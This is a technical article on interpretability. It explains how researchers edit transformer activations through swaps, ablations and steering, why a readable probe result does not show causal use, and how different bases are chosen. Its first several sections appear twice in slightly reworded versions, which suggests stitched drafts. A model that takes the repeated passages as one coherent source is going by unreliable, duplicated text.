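# Editing Transformer Activations in a Learned Basis: Swaps, Ablations, Steering, and How to Tell Whether an Effect Is Causal

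## What an activation edit is and what it can show

An activation edit is a change that an experimenter makes to a neural network's internal state during a run to see how the output responds. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers edit the activations of language models to learn what an internal state represents or to control what the model does, and the same operation can serve either purpose. In much recent work, they edit only a few directions within an activation. These directions come from a learned basis, which is a set of directions obtained from data, gradients or training.

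An activation edit takes a few lines of code, but interpreting it is harder because almost any edit changes the output, including edits unrelated to the content under study.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A single run of this computation, from input to scores, is called a forward pass.

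Each token occupies a position, and at each position the model holds a vector, the residual stream. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied, this vector is a list of 3,584 numbers. The model updates it in a fixed series of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was there already. If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

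h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, spell out the consequence: the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the input embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the start) and everything the layers so far have added to it. A late layer can therefore pick up something that a much earlier one wrote.

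At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another function then converts the logits into probabilities. The token with the highest logit is the model's top answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 study behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's top answer was "8". The obvious way to reach it is to work out which animal spins webs and then recall how many legs that animal has. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the residual stream at intermediate layers, using a method that lists the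 words an activation tends to make the model say. This finding is consistent with the model reaching "8" by way of "spider", but the model could also have learned a direct association between webs, legs and the number eight, with "spider" as a by-product that no later layer needs.

### Changing one activation

An edit can help decide between these accounts because it is an intervention. The experimenter runs the model on the prompt and records the logits, then runs it again with the same prompt and weights. In the second run, the experimenter replaces the activation at one site (a particular layer, token position and component) and lets the model recompute everything that comes after. Earlier layers don't change, and neither do earlier positions, because attention in these models carries information only forward through the text. Any difference between the two sets of logits is therefore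 an effect of the edit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the effect of editing an internal object o as

ΔF(o) = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

Here õ is the replacement and F is a number the experimenter computes from the output. The "do" is standard notation in causal inference for setting a variable rather than observing its value. A common choice for F is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. For the spider prompt, F could be the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6", which should fall if an edit makes the model treat the animal as an ant. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" inside the activations did change the top answer from "8" to "6".

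Researchers developed methods of this kind between 2020 and 2022. Vig and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in language models using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues (2021) developed causal abstraction, whose interchange interventions put activations from one input into a run on another to test whether those activations correspond to a variable in a proposed algorithm. Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to locate factual associations in GPT models, restoring clean activations piece by piece in a run on corrupted input.

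### Why a readable quantity may not be a used one

Researchers usually read a quantity out of an activation with a probe, a simple model (often a linear regression) trained to predict the quantity from the activation. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activation contains the information in a form that a simple model can extract. This does not show whether any later step of the forward pass uses that information.

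Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, constructed a case in which the two come apart. They trained small transformers from scratch to extract a digit. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model has to report the coefficient of Bᴰ in the base-B expansion of N. For N = 255 and B = 16 the answer is 15 at position 0, 15 again at position 1, and 00 at position 2. The general formula is

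y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

and it suggests a procedure: compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, drop the fraction, and take the remainder on division by B. Three networks with different random seeds averaged 99.83% correct on combinations of N and B that were absent from their training data.

Linear probes found every step of this procedure. At the position of the token that specifies D, they recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00, and both N/Bᴰ and its rounded-down version with an R² of 0.96. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50 on the same targets, so the probes were not just picking up simple correlations with the input. However, untrained networks with the same architecture also gave substantial probe scores, in some cases nearly as high as the trained ones, which was a warning sign.

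Attention moves information between positions through key and value vectors. In their causal test, Darade and Thorat replaced the key and value vectors that the answer-producing positions receive from the D position with those from a second prompt, which differed from the first only in N, only in B, or only in D. If these vectors carried N/Bᴰ, changing any of the three should have altered the answer. Changing N or B altered no answers, while changing D switched 99.84% of answers to the correct answer for the second prompt. The vectors therefore carried the digit position but nothing about N or B that affected behaviour, even though a probe could read N/Bᴰ at the D position almost perfectly.

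Darade and Thorat show that a readable quantity can go unused along the route where one would most expect its use. They do not show that the model skips the arithmetic altogether. They did not analyze the computation at the answer positions, where N, B and D finally come together, and something like the formula may well be computed there. They also studied only ten-layer networks on a single task, and did not estimate how common this is in large language models.

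Some evidence suggests that the gap exists in large models too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, into features, which are directions that a separate network had learned to extract from the activations. Some of these features were important to the probe and also scored high on a gradient measure of the model's sensitivity to them. Removing those features flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equal number that were important only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. Although the probe was accurate, much of what it relied on had little effect on the model's outputs.

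Whether a model uses a concept can also depend on the task. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations*, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the word "Spanish" was readable from its activations at similar rates under four kinds of task. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those activations. When asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language, the model changed its answers to fit French. On the other two tasks, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted in the text.

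Probes are still useful. Barez and colleagues recommend using them to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with causal methods, and Darade and Thorat used their probes this way.

### Three claims about a successful edit

Three claims about a successful edit are easily confused. The weakest, a bare effect, is that the edit changed the output. A stronger claim, a controlled effect, is that the output changed because of the specific content edited and not because the edit disturbed the model in general. The strongest, natural use, is that the unedited model relies on that content to produce its output. Shih and colleagues draw a similar distinction between behavioural efficacy, directional specificity and state-like use, although state-like use specifically means that later computation treats the edited value as the state it is supposed to be.

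Suppose someone adds a large amount of "ant" to the activations on the spider prompt, and the answer changes from "8" to "6". This is a bare effect. If adding the same amount of an unrelated word leaves the answer at "8", that suggests a controlled effect. Neither result shows that the model uses "spider" as an intermediate step to reach "8" when nobody edits its activations. Showing that requires further evidence about the content the model produces on its own.

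Editing an activation nearly always changes the output at least slightly. The logits depend continuously on earlier activations, and the residual stream carries whatever an edit adds into later layers. Every logit would stay exactly the same only by coincidence or if the edited activation were cut off from the output. Observing that the output changed therefore rules out very little. Even a large change may not be more informative, because edits without any relevant content can also produce large changes.

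*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In a fully trained 160-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.790 on average. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the activation from a matching prompt that had another name there, this difference fell by 4.123. It fell by 4.126 when they used a random vector of the same length instead. Dahiya and Blondin therefore attribute the effect to disrupting the state at that position, not to the name they transferred. Without the random-vector comparison, the first drop could have been mistaken for an effect of the new name, though it did show that the model's preference depended on this position.

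Other experiments point the same way:

- In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), skipping a single attention or MLP block in one layer changed the agent's chosen action in up to 29.2% of cases. The edit had no intended target, and the paper treats it as a control for disruption.
- *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model with a random direction and found that the rate of the outcome it was tracking fell by 7 to 8 percentage points at the highest strength. Steering along the directions under study did much more than this, so here the random edit helped to establish a controlled effect.
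- Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, removed the directions from which a probe could read the distance between matching brackets. At low ranks (that is, when they removed only a few directions) this had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing equally many random directions did substantial harm.

In the bracket result, the edit along a random direction did more damage than the edit with chosen content. An experimenter who had tried only random directions would have seen a large effect but learned nothing about distance.

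An edit nearly always changes the logits, but it can do so without changing the top answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to push a model towards a different answer by steering its activations in the direction a probe favoured, with a push 0.4 times as long as the activation. At the position where the model gives its answer, this changed none of 400 answers. The editing code was working, since the same kind of edit at other positions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. The experimenters had decided beforehand that the experiment would be uninterpretable if this check failed, and they drew no causal conclusion in either direction. That seems to me the right policy for null results in general, because, as Barez and colleagues note, unchanged behaviour after a removal does not show that the information went unused. The model may hold a second copy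 or reach the answer by another path.

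## What an activation edit is and what it can show

An activation edit is a change to a neural network's internal state during a run. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers edit the activations of language models either to learn what an internal state represents, by observing how the output responds, or to control what the model does. The same operation can serve both purposes. In much recent work, the edit changes only a few directions within an activation. These directions come from a learned basis, which is a set of directions that researchers obtain from data, gradients or training.

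An activation edit takes a few lines of code to make but is harder to interpret, because almost any edit changes something in the output, even one unrelated to the content under study.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. One run of this computation is called a forward pass.

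Each token occupies a position, and at each position the model holds a vector, the residual stream. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied, this vector is a list of 3,584 numbers. The model updates it in a fixed series of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was there already. If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

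h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, spell out the consequence: the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the input embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the start) and everything the layers so far have added to it. A late layer can therefore pick up something that a much earlier one wrote.

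At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another function converts the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the model's top answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 study behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that a model's top answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" was "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the obvious way to reach the answer is to work out which animal spins webs and then recall how many legs it has. The researchers found "spider" in the residual stream at intermediate layers, using a method that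 lists the words an activation tends to make the model say. The model may have used "spider" to reach "8", or it may have learned a direct association between webs, legs and the number eight, with "spider" as a by-product that no later layer uses.

### Changing one activation

An edit can help decide between these accounts because it is an intervention. The experimenter runs the model on the prompt and records the logits, then runs it again with the same prompt and weights but replaces the activation at one site (a particular layer, token position and component) and lets the model recompute everything after it. Earlier layers stay the same, and so do earlier positions, because attention in these models carries information only forward through the text. Any difference between the two sets of logits is therefore an effect of the edit.

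Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the effect of editing an internal object o as

ΔF(o) = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

Here õ is the replacement and F is a number the experimenter computes from the output. The "do" is standard notation in causal inference for setting a variable by hand rather than observing its value. F is often the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. For the spider prompt, it could be the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6", which should fall if an edit makes the model treat the animal as an ant. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" inside the activations did change the top answer from "8" to "6".

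Methods of this kind developed between 2020 and 2022. Vig and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in language models using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues (2021) developed causal abstraction, which tests whether a model's activations correspond to a variable in a proposed algorithm. Its interchange interventions put activations from one input into a run on another. Meng and colleagues (2022) located factual associations in GPT models using causal tracing, which restores clean activations piece by piece in a run on corrupted input.

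### Why a readable quantity may not be a used one

Researchers usually read a quantity out of an activation with a probe, a simple model (often a linear regression) trained to predict the quantity from the activation. If the probe does well on new examples, the activation contains the information in a form that a simple model can extract. This doesn't show whether any later step of the forward pass uses that information.

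Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, constructed a case in which the two come apart. They trained small transformers from scratch to extract a digit. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model has to report the coefficient of Bᴰ in the base-B expansion of N. For N = 255 and B = 16 the answer is 15 at position 0, 15 again at position 1, and 00 at position 2. The general formula is

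y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

and it suggests a procedure: compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, drop the fraction, and take the remainder on division by B. Three networks with different random seeds averaged 99.83% correct on combinations of N and B that were absent from their training data.

Linear probes recovered every step of this procedure. At the position of the token that specifies D, they recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00, and both N/Bᴰ and its rounded-down version with an R² of 0.96. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50 on the same targets, so the probes were not just picking up simple correlations with the input. But untrained networks with the same architecture also gave substantial probe scores, in some cases nearly as high as those of the trained networks.

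Darade and Thorat tested causally what the positions that produce the answer receive from the D position. Attention moves information between positions through key and value vectors, so they replaced the ones the answer positions get from the D position with those from a second prompt. This prompt differed from the first only in N, only in B, or only in D. If these vectors carried N/Bᴰ, changing any of the three should have altered the answer. Changing only N or only B altered no answers, while changing only D switched 99.84% of answers to the correct answer for the second prompt. The vectors therefore carried the digit position but nothing about N or B that affected behaviour, even though a probe could read N/Bᴰ almost perfectly at the D position.

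This result does not rule out that the model does the arithmetic. Darade and Thorat did not analyze the computation at the answer positions, where N, B and D finally come together, and something like the formula may well be computed there. The study shows that a readable quantity can go unused along the route where one would most expect the model to use it. It covers only small networks with a single task, and does not estimate how common this is in large language models.

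Some evidence suggests that the gap exists in larger models too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, into features, which are directions that a separate network had learned to extract from the activations. It ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

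A model can also use a concept for some tasks and not for others. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the word "Spanish" was readable from its activations at similar rates under four kinds of task. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in those activations. The model's answers changed to match when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence in the middle of the text.

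Probes are still useful. Barez and colleagues recommend them for generating hypotheses, which causal methods then test, and Darade and Thorat used theirs this way.

### Three claims about a successful edit

When an edit works, three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is a bare effect, meaning that the edit changed the output. A controlled effect is stronger, because it means the output changed due to the content edited and not general disturbance. The strongest is natural use, meaning that the unedited model relies on that content to produce its output. Shih and colleagues similarly distinguish behavioural efficacy, directional specificity and state-like use, although state-like use has a more specific requirement, that later computation uses the edited value as the state it is supposed to be.

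Suppose adding a large amount of "ant" to the activations on the spider prompt changes the answer to "6". This is a bare effect. If adding the same amount of an unrelated word leaves the answer at "8", that is evidence of a controlled effect. Neither result shows that the unedited model uses "spider" as an intermediate step in reaching "8". Showing that requires further evidence about the content the model produces without edits.

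Editing an activation nearly always changes the model's output. The logits depend continuously on earlier activations, and the residual stream carries whatever an edit adds into later layers. Every logit would stay exactly the same only by coincidence or if the edited activation had no path to the output. A change in the output therefore rules out very little. A large change is not necessarily more informative, because edits without any relevant content can also produce large changes.

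Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, compared an activation swap with a random replacement. Their prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In a fully trained 160-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.790 on average. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the activation from a matching prompt that had another name there, this logit difference fell by 4.123. When they used a random vector of the same length instead, it fell by 4.126. They therefore attribute the effect to disrupting the state at that position, not to the name they transferred. The swap alone still showed that the model's preference depended on this position.

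Edits with no intended target can also disrupt language model agents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), skipping a single attention or MLP block in one layer changed the agent's chosen action in up to 29.2% of cases. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model with a random direction, which lowered the rate of the outcome under study by 7.8 percentage points at the highest strength. Steering along a direction found with a probe raised or lowered the rate by much more, so the random edit served as a control that helped establish the effect.

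Removing random directions can do more damage than removing directions chosen for what they encode. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets. Removing only a few of the directions from which a probe could read the distance between brackets hardly changed accuracy, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it substantially. An experimenter who tried only the random directions would have seen a large effect without learning anything about the role of distance.

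"Nearly always" applies to the logits. The top answer is a coarser measure and can stay the same when the logits change. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to change a model's answer by steering its activations in the direction a probe favoured, with a push 0.4 times as long as the activation. At the position where the model gives its answer, this changed none of 400 answers. The editing code did have an effect elsewhere, since the same kind of edit at other positions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. The experimenters had decided beforehand that a failure of this check would make the experiment uninterpretable, and they drew no causal conclusion in either direction. Even when the editing method works, an unchanged answer needs cautious interpretation, because a model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer by another path.

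A controlled effect can exist without good evidence of natural use. Shih and colleagues tested function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They added the vector during runs on prompts whose worked examples they had shuffled, so that the English words no longer matched the Spanish ones. In a Llama model, the effect was specific to the task's vector. In a Qwen model, on a different task, several other directions of the same size worked as well, so even the controlled effect is in doubt there. The vector that worked in Llama was 26 times as long as the median difference between the model's own activations on the shuffled and correct prompts, and an edit of that median size did very little. Adding the vector pushes the Llama model towards Spanish, but the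 experiment gives little reason to think that the model normally produces anything like it at that layer when translating.

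## Choosing a basis and reading coordinates in it

An experimenter can replace a whole activation without choosing a basis, but changing part of one requires a basis to define the parts. A model stores each activation as a list of numbers, which are its coordinates along the raw axes. One can also write the same vector as a weighted sum of other directions, and changing one coordinate then moves the activation along one of those directions instead of a raw axis. Researchers use several kinds of basis, which differ in how much effort they take to find and in how much evidence there is that the model uses their directions.

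### Raw dimensions and neurons

Using the raw axes takes no extra work, because the model already stores its activations in them. In theory they should have no special meaning. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix. Ignoring normalization, we could multiply every residual stream activation by any invertible matrix M, absorb M and its inverse into the model's weight matrices, and get a model with different coordinates but the same outputs.

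Trained models depart from this picture. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which equals 3 for a normal distribution and is larger when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the raw axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They ruled out normalization and rounding error as causes and suspected Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent.

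An axis can have extreme values without representing anything. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for meaning more directly in 12 language models. They matched each dimension of one model to the best-correlated dimension of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 in the raw axes and 0.25 after a random rotation of one model. This gap is small, but it was in the same direction in all 12 pairs of models, and they found similar gaps when they matched dimensions to brain recordings and to linguistic features. A rotation fitted to maximize the match did much better than the raw axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical".

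*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In nine copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different random seeds, the rotation that best aligned one copy's activations with another's was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. The two results are probably compatible, since a test of the whole rotation could easily miss a preference as slight as the one de Varda and colleagues measured. Either way, directions found in one model do not carry over to another without a fitted map.

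*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) still uses the raw dimensions, but keeps only the sign of each. It defines a concept as the set of dimensions whose signs separate the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. Replacing every magnitude in the final activation with 1 preserved 56–94% of top-5 next-token accuracy across four models, while shuffling the signs reduced it to zero. Flipping a concept's signs during a run lowered the logits of its tokens, but only when more than about 200 to 500 dimensions were flipped. Flipping random dimensions did not lower them. A single raw dimension is therefore a poor unit for an edit, even if the dimensions carry some meaning collectively.

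The case for using MLP neurons as a basis is stronger. Each MLP maps the residual stream to a longer vector, whose entries are the neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Rotating that vector would change what the model computes, so the architecture singles out these axes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that preserve Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form ("the parents are", not "is") when all other neurons stay at their average values. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of this preference. Doing the same with the MLP's outputs, which another matrix has already mapped into the residual stream, required about 100 times as many units.

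### Directions fitted to activations

Principal component analysis needs only a sample of activations, without labels. It subtracts their mean and finds the orthogonal directions along which they vary most, which are the singular vectors of the centered data matrix. This takes little compute, but a direction with high variance may matter little to later layers. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient of a token's logit with respect to an activation, which is the direction in which that logit rises fastest. In two open models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, these gradients lay almost entirely outside the span of the first 64 principal directions.

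For a concept chosen in advance, the simplest method is to subtract the mean activation on prompts without the concept from the mean on prompts with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for example, records the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracts the mean over 100 other concepts. This method takes few runs, but the resulting direction also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts. Another option is to train a linear probe on labelled examples and use its weights as the direction. That direction best predicts the label, but it may not be the best one for steering.

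Researchers can also use gradient descent to fit a rotation (an orthogonal matrix) that gives each variable of interest its own few coordinates. This takes more compute than the other methods here, and the supervised versions require a hypothesis about which variables the model uses.

### Sparse autoencoders

None of these bases has more directions than the activation has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more features than that by giving them directions that are not quite orthogonal, which it can do as long as only a few are active at once. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives this behavior as a reason to look for units other than neurons.

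A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to find such directions. Given an activation x, it computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

where g is a nonlinear function, traditionally one that sets negative values to zero. The vector f is longer than x, often 8 or 32 times as long. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of f, which pushes most entries of f to zero. The columns of W_dec then serve as the directions and the entries of f as the coordinates. The reconstruction is imperfect, so an exact account of the activation also includes an error term, x − x̂, that the dictionary does not explain.

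Training an SAE usually takes millions of activations, and researchers repeat it for each layer and model. There is also reason to doubt that SAEs find the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with partly random directions or activation patterns did about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. An edit that works in an SAE basis is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the right features. McCann reports that an SAE trained on one Pythia copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would, until a rotation aligned the two.

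In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) compared several of these bases on GPT-2 Small. They used five cases in which earlier work had established what information the model uses and where. In each case they divided the activation into groups of coordinates and replaced one group at a time with its value from another prompt. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was across groups. It is 0 when all groups have equal effects and approaches 1 when one group has the whole effect.

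| Basis | Mean concentration of the effect |
|---|---|
| Raw axes | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components (two orderings) | 0.32 and 0.38 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Trained rotation | 0.71 |

The trained rotation was their own, fitted without labels to make the groups as independent as possible. They also used its group sizes for every basis, which may have favoured it. Still, the raw axes did no better than random ones, which fits with the slight advantage they had in the study by de Varda and colleagues.

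### J-lens vectors

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer. This method found "spider" in the activations on the web-spinning prompt. It derives the directions from how a small change to an activation alters the model's output.

Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. To a first approximation, the final layer's residual stream at position t′, which is either t or a later position, changes by

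Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number. It depends on the prompt and on both positions. The J-lens averages over all of these:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The fixed matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits is the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. If u is the row for some token, then, ignoring the final normalization, δ changes that token's logit on average by about

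u · (J_ℓ δ) = (J_ℓᵀu) · δ

The vector v = J_ℓᵀu is the token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ, and the J-lens vectors for all tokens are the rows of W_U J_ℓ. Among all changes δ of a given small length, the one along v raises the token's logit most.

*Verbalizable Representations* averaged over 1,000 prompts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) used 256 passages of 128 tokens each for most of the open models it studied. The computation requires no labels and is done once per model. Hugging Face's *jacobian lens* page has ready-made lenses for some models.

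Averaging matters because the Jacobian on a single prompt mixes what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say with how the model is using it on that prompt. On the spider prompt, a push towards "spider" may raise the logit of "8", since the question is about legs. In other contexts, the same push would raise the logit of "web", "arachnid" or "spider". Averaging over many contexts should remove most of the link to "8" while preserving the tendency to say "spider".

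Because a J-lens vector is an average, it may describe any particular prompt badly. Gu and colleagues derive a limit that applies to every method with one fixed direction per token and layer. Let κ be the average cosine between the gradients of a token's logit in different contexts. Then no fixed direction can have an average cosine above √κ with those gradients. Halfway through their two models, this limit averaged only 0.30 and 0.35 across tokens. However, their gradients measure only the effect on the next token, while the J-lens by design also includes effects on later tokens.

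An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, this gives the token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, and using it assumes that directions mean the same thing at every layer. In *Verbalizable Representations*, the J-lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last several layers. The J-lens also gave interpretable words at earlier layers where the logit lens did not, though its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the model.

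Other comparisons are mixed. Gu and colleagues measured how far each lens's predictions were from the model's actual output, averaged over layers. The J-lens was much closer in SmolLM3-3B (7.5 nats against 29.1) but slightly further away in OLMo3-7B (6.2 against 5.7). In a small informal replication on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token at every layer of the small model and at all but one layer of the medium one. That replication fitted the lens on at most 150 text sequences. It also tested only reading, so it provides little evidence about whether edits along J-lens vectors work. Murphy and Brostow got results more favourable to the J-lens when they compared how models from different families arrange the same words. The average similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.78 for late-layer J-lens vectors and 0.64 for the unembedding rows alone,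 which suggests that the Jacobian adds structure that independently trained models share.

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to name has no vector of its own.

### Coordinates and inner products

Once the directions are fixed, the experimenter has to work out how much of each one an activation contains. In an orthonormal basis, where the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the coordinate along a direction is just the inner product of that direction with the activation. Raw axes, principal components and trained rotations all give orthonormal bases.

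Differences of means, probe weights, SAE directions and J-lens vectors are generally not orthogonal, and for them the inner product and the coordinate come apart. Take the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and the activation x = (3, 1). The inner products are

a · x = 3

b · x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The coordinates of x = (3, 1) in the basis a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8) are the numbers c₁ and c₂ for which c₁a + c₂b = x. The second entry gives 0.8c₂ = 1, so c₂ = 1.25, and the first gives c₁ + 0.6 × 1.25 = 3, so c₁ = 2.25. The inner products a · x = 3 and b · x = 2.6 are larger because a and b are not orthogonal. Since a · b = 0.6, a · x includes 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 from b. Using the inner products as coordinates would give 3a + 2.6b = (4.56, 2.08) instead of x.

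For a few directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, the general formula is

c = V†x = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀx

where the columns of V are the directions and V† is its pseudoinverse. The formula requires that no direction is a combination of the others. It gives the combination of directions closest to x, and leaves a remainder at right angles to all of them.

The difference matters when someone edits the activation. One way to remove a from x is to subtract 2.25a, using the coordinate. This leaves (0.75, 1), which equals 1.25b, so the content attributed to b is intact. Another way is to subtract 3a, using the inner product, which leaves (0, 1). The inner product with a is then zero, but the coordinates are −0.75 and 1.25, so in terms of a and b the edit has removed too much of a. The first edit suits a claim about what the activation is made of, and the second suits a claim that later layers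 can no longer read anything along a. Experimenters should say which one they used, since the edits also differ in size.

A coordinate also depends on which other directions are in the set. The coordinate of x along a is 3 when a is the only direction, and it drops to 2.25 when b is added. If there are more directions than dimensions, as in an SAE dictionary or the full set of J-lens vectors, the coordinates are not unique. For example, after adding a third direction, d = (0, 1), we can write x exactly as 2.25a + 1.25b, as 3a + d, or in infinitely many other ways. The pseudoinverse gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares, 2.22a + 1.30b − 0.04d, which uses all three directions. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, a solution that uses every direction would be close to useless.

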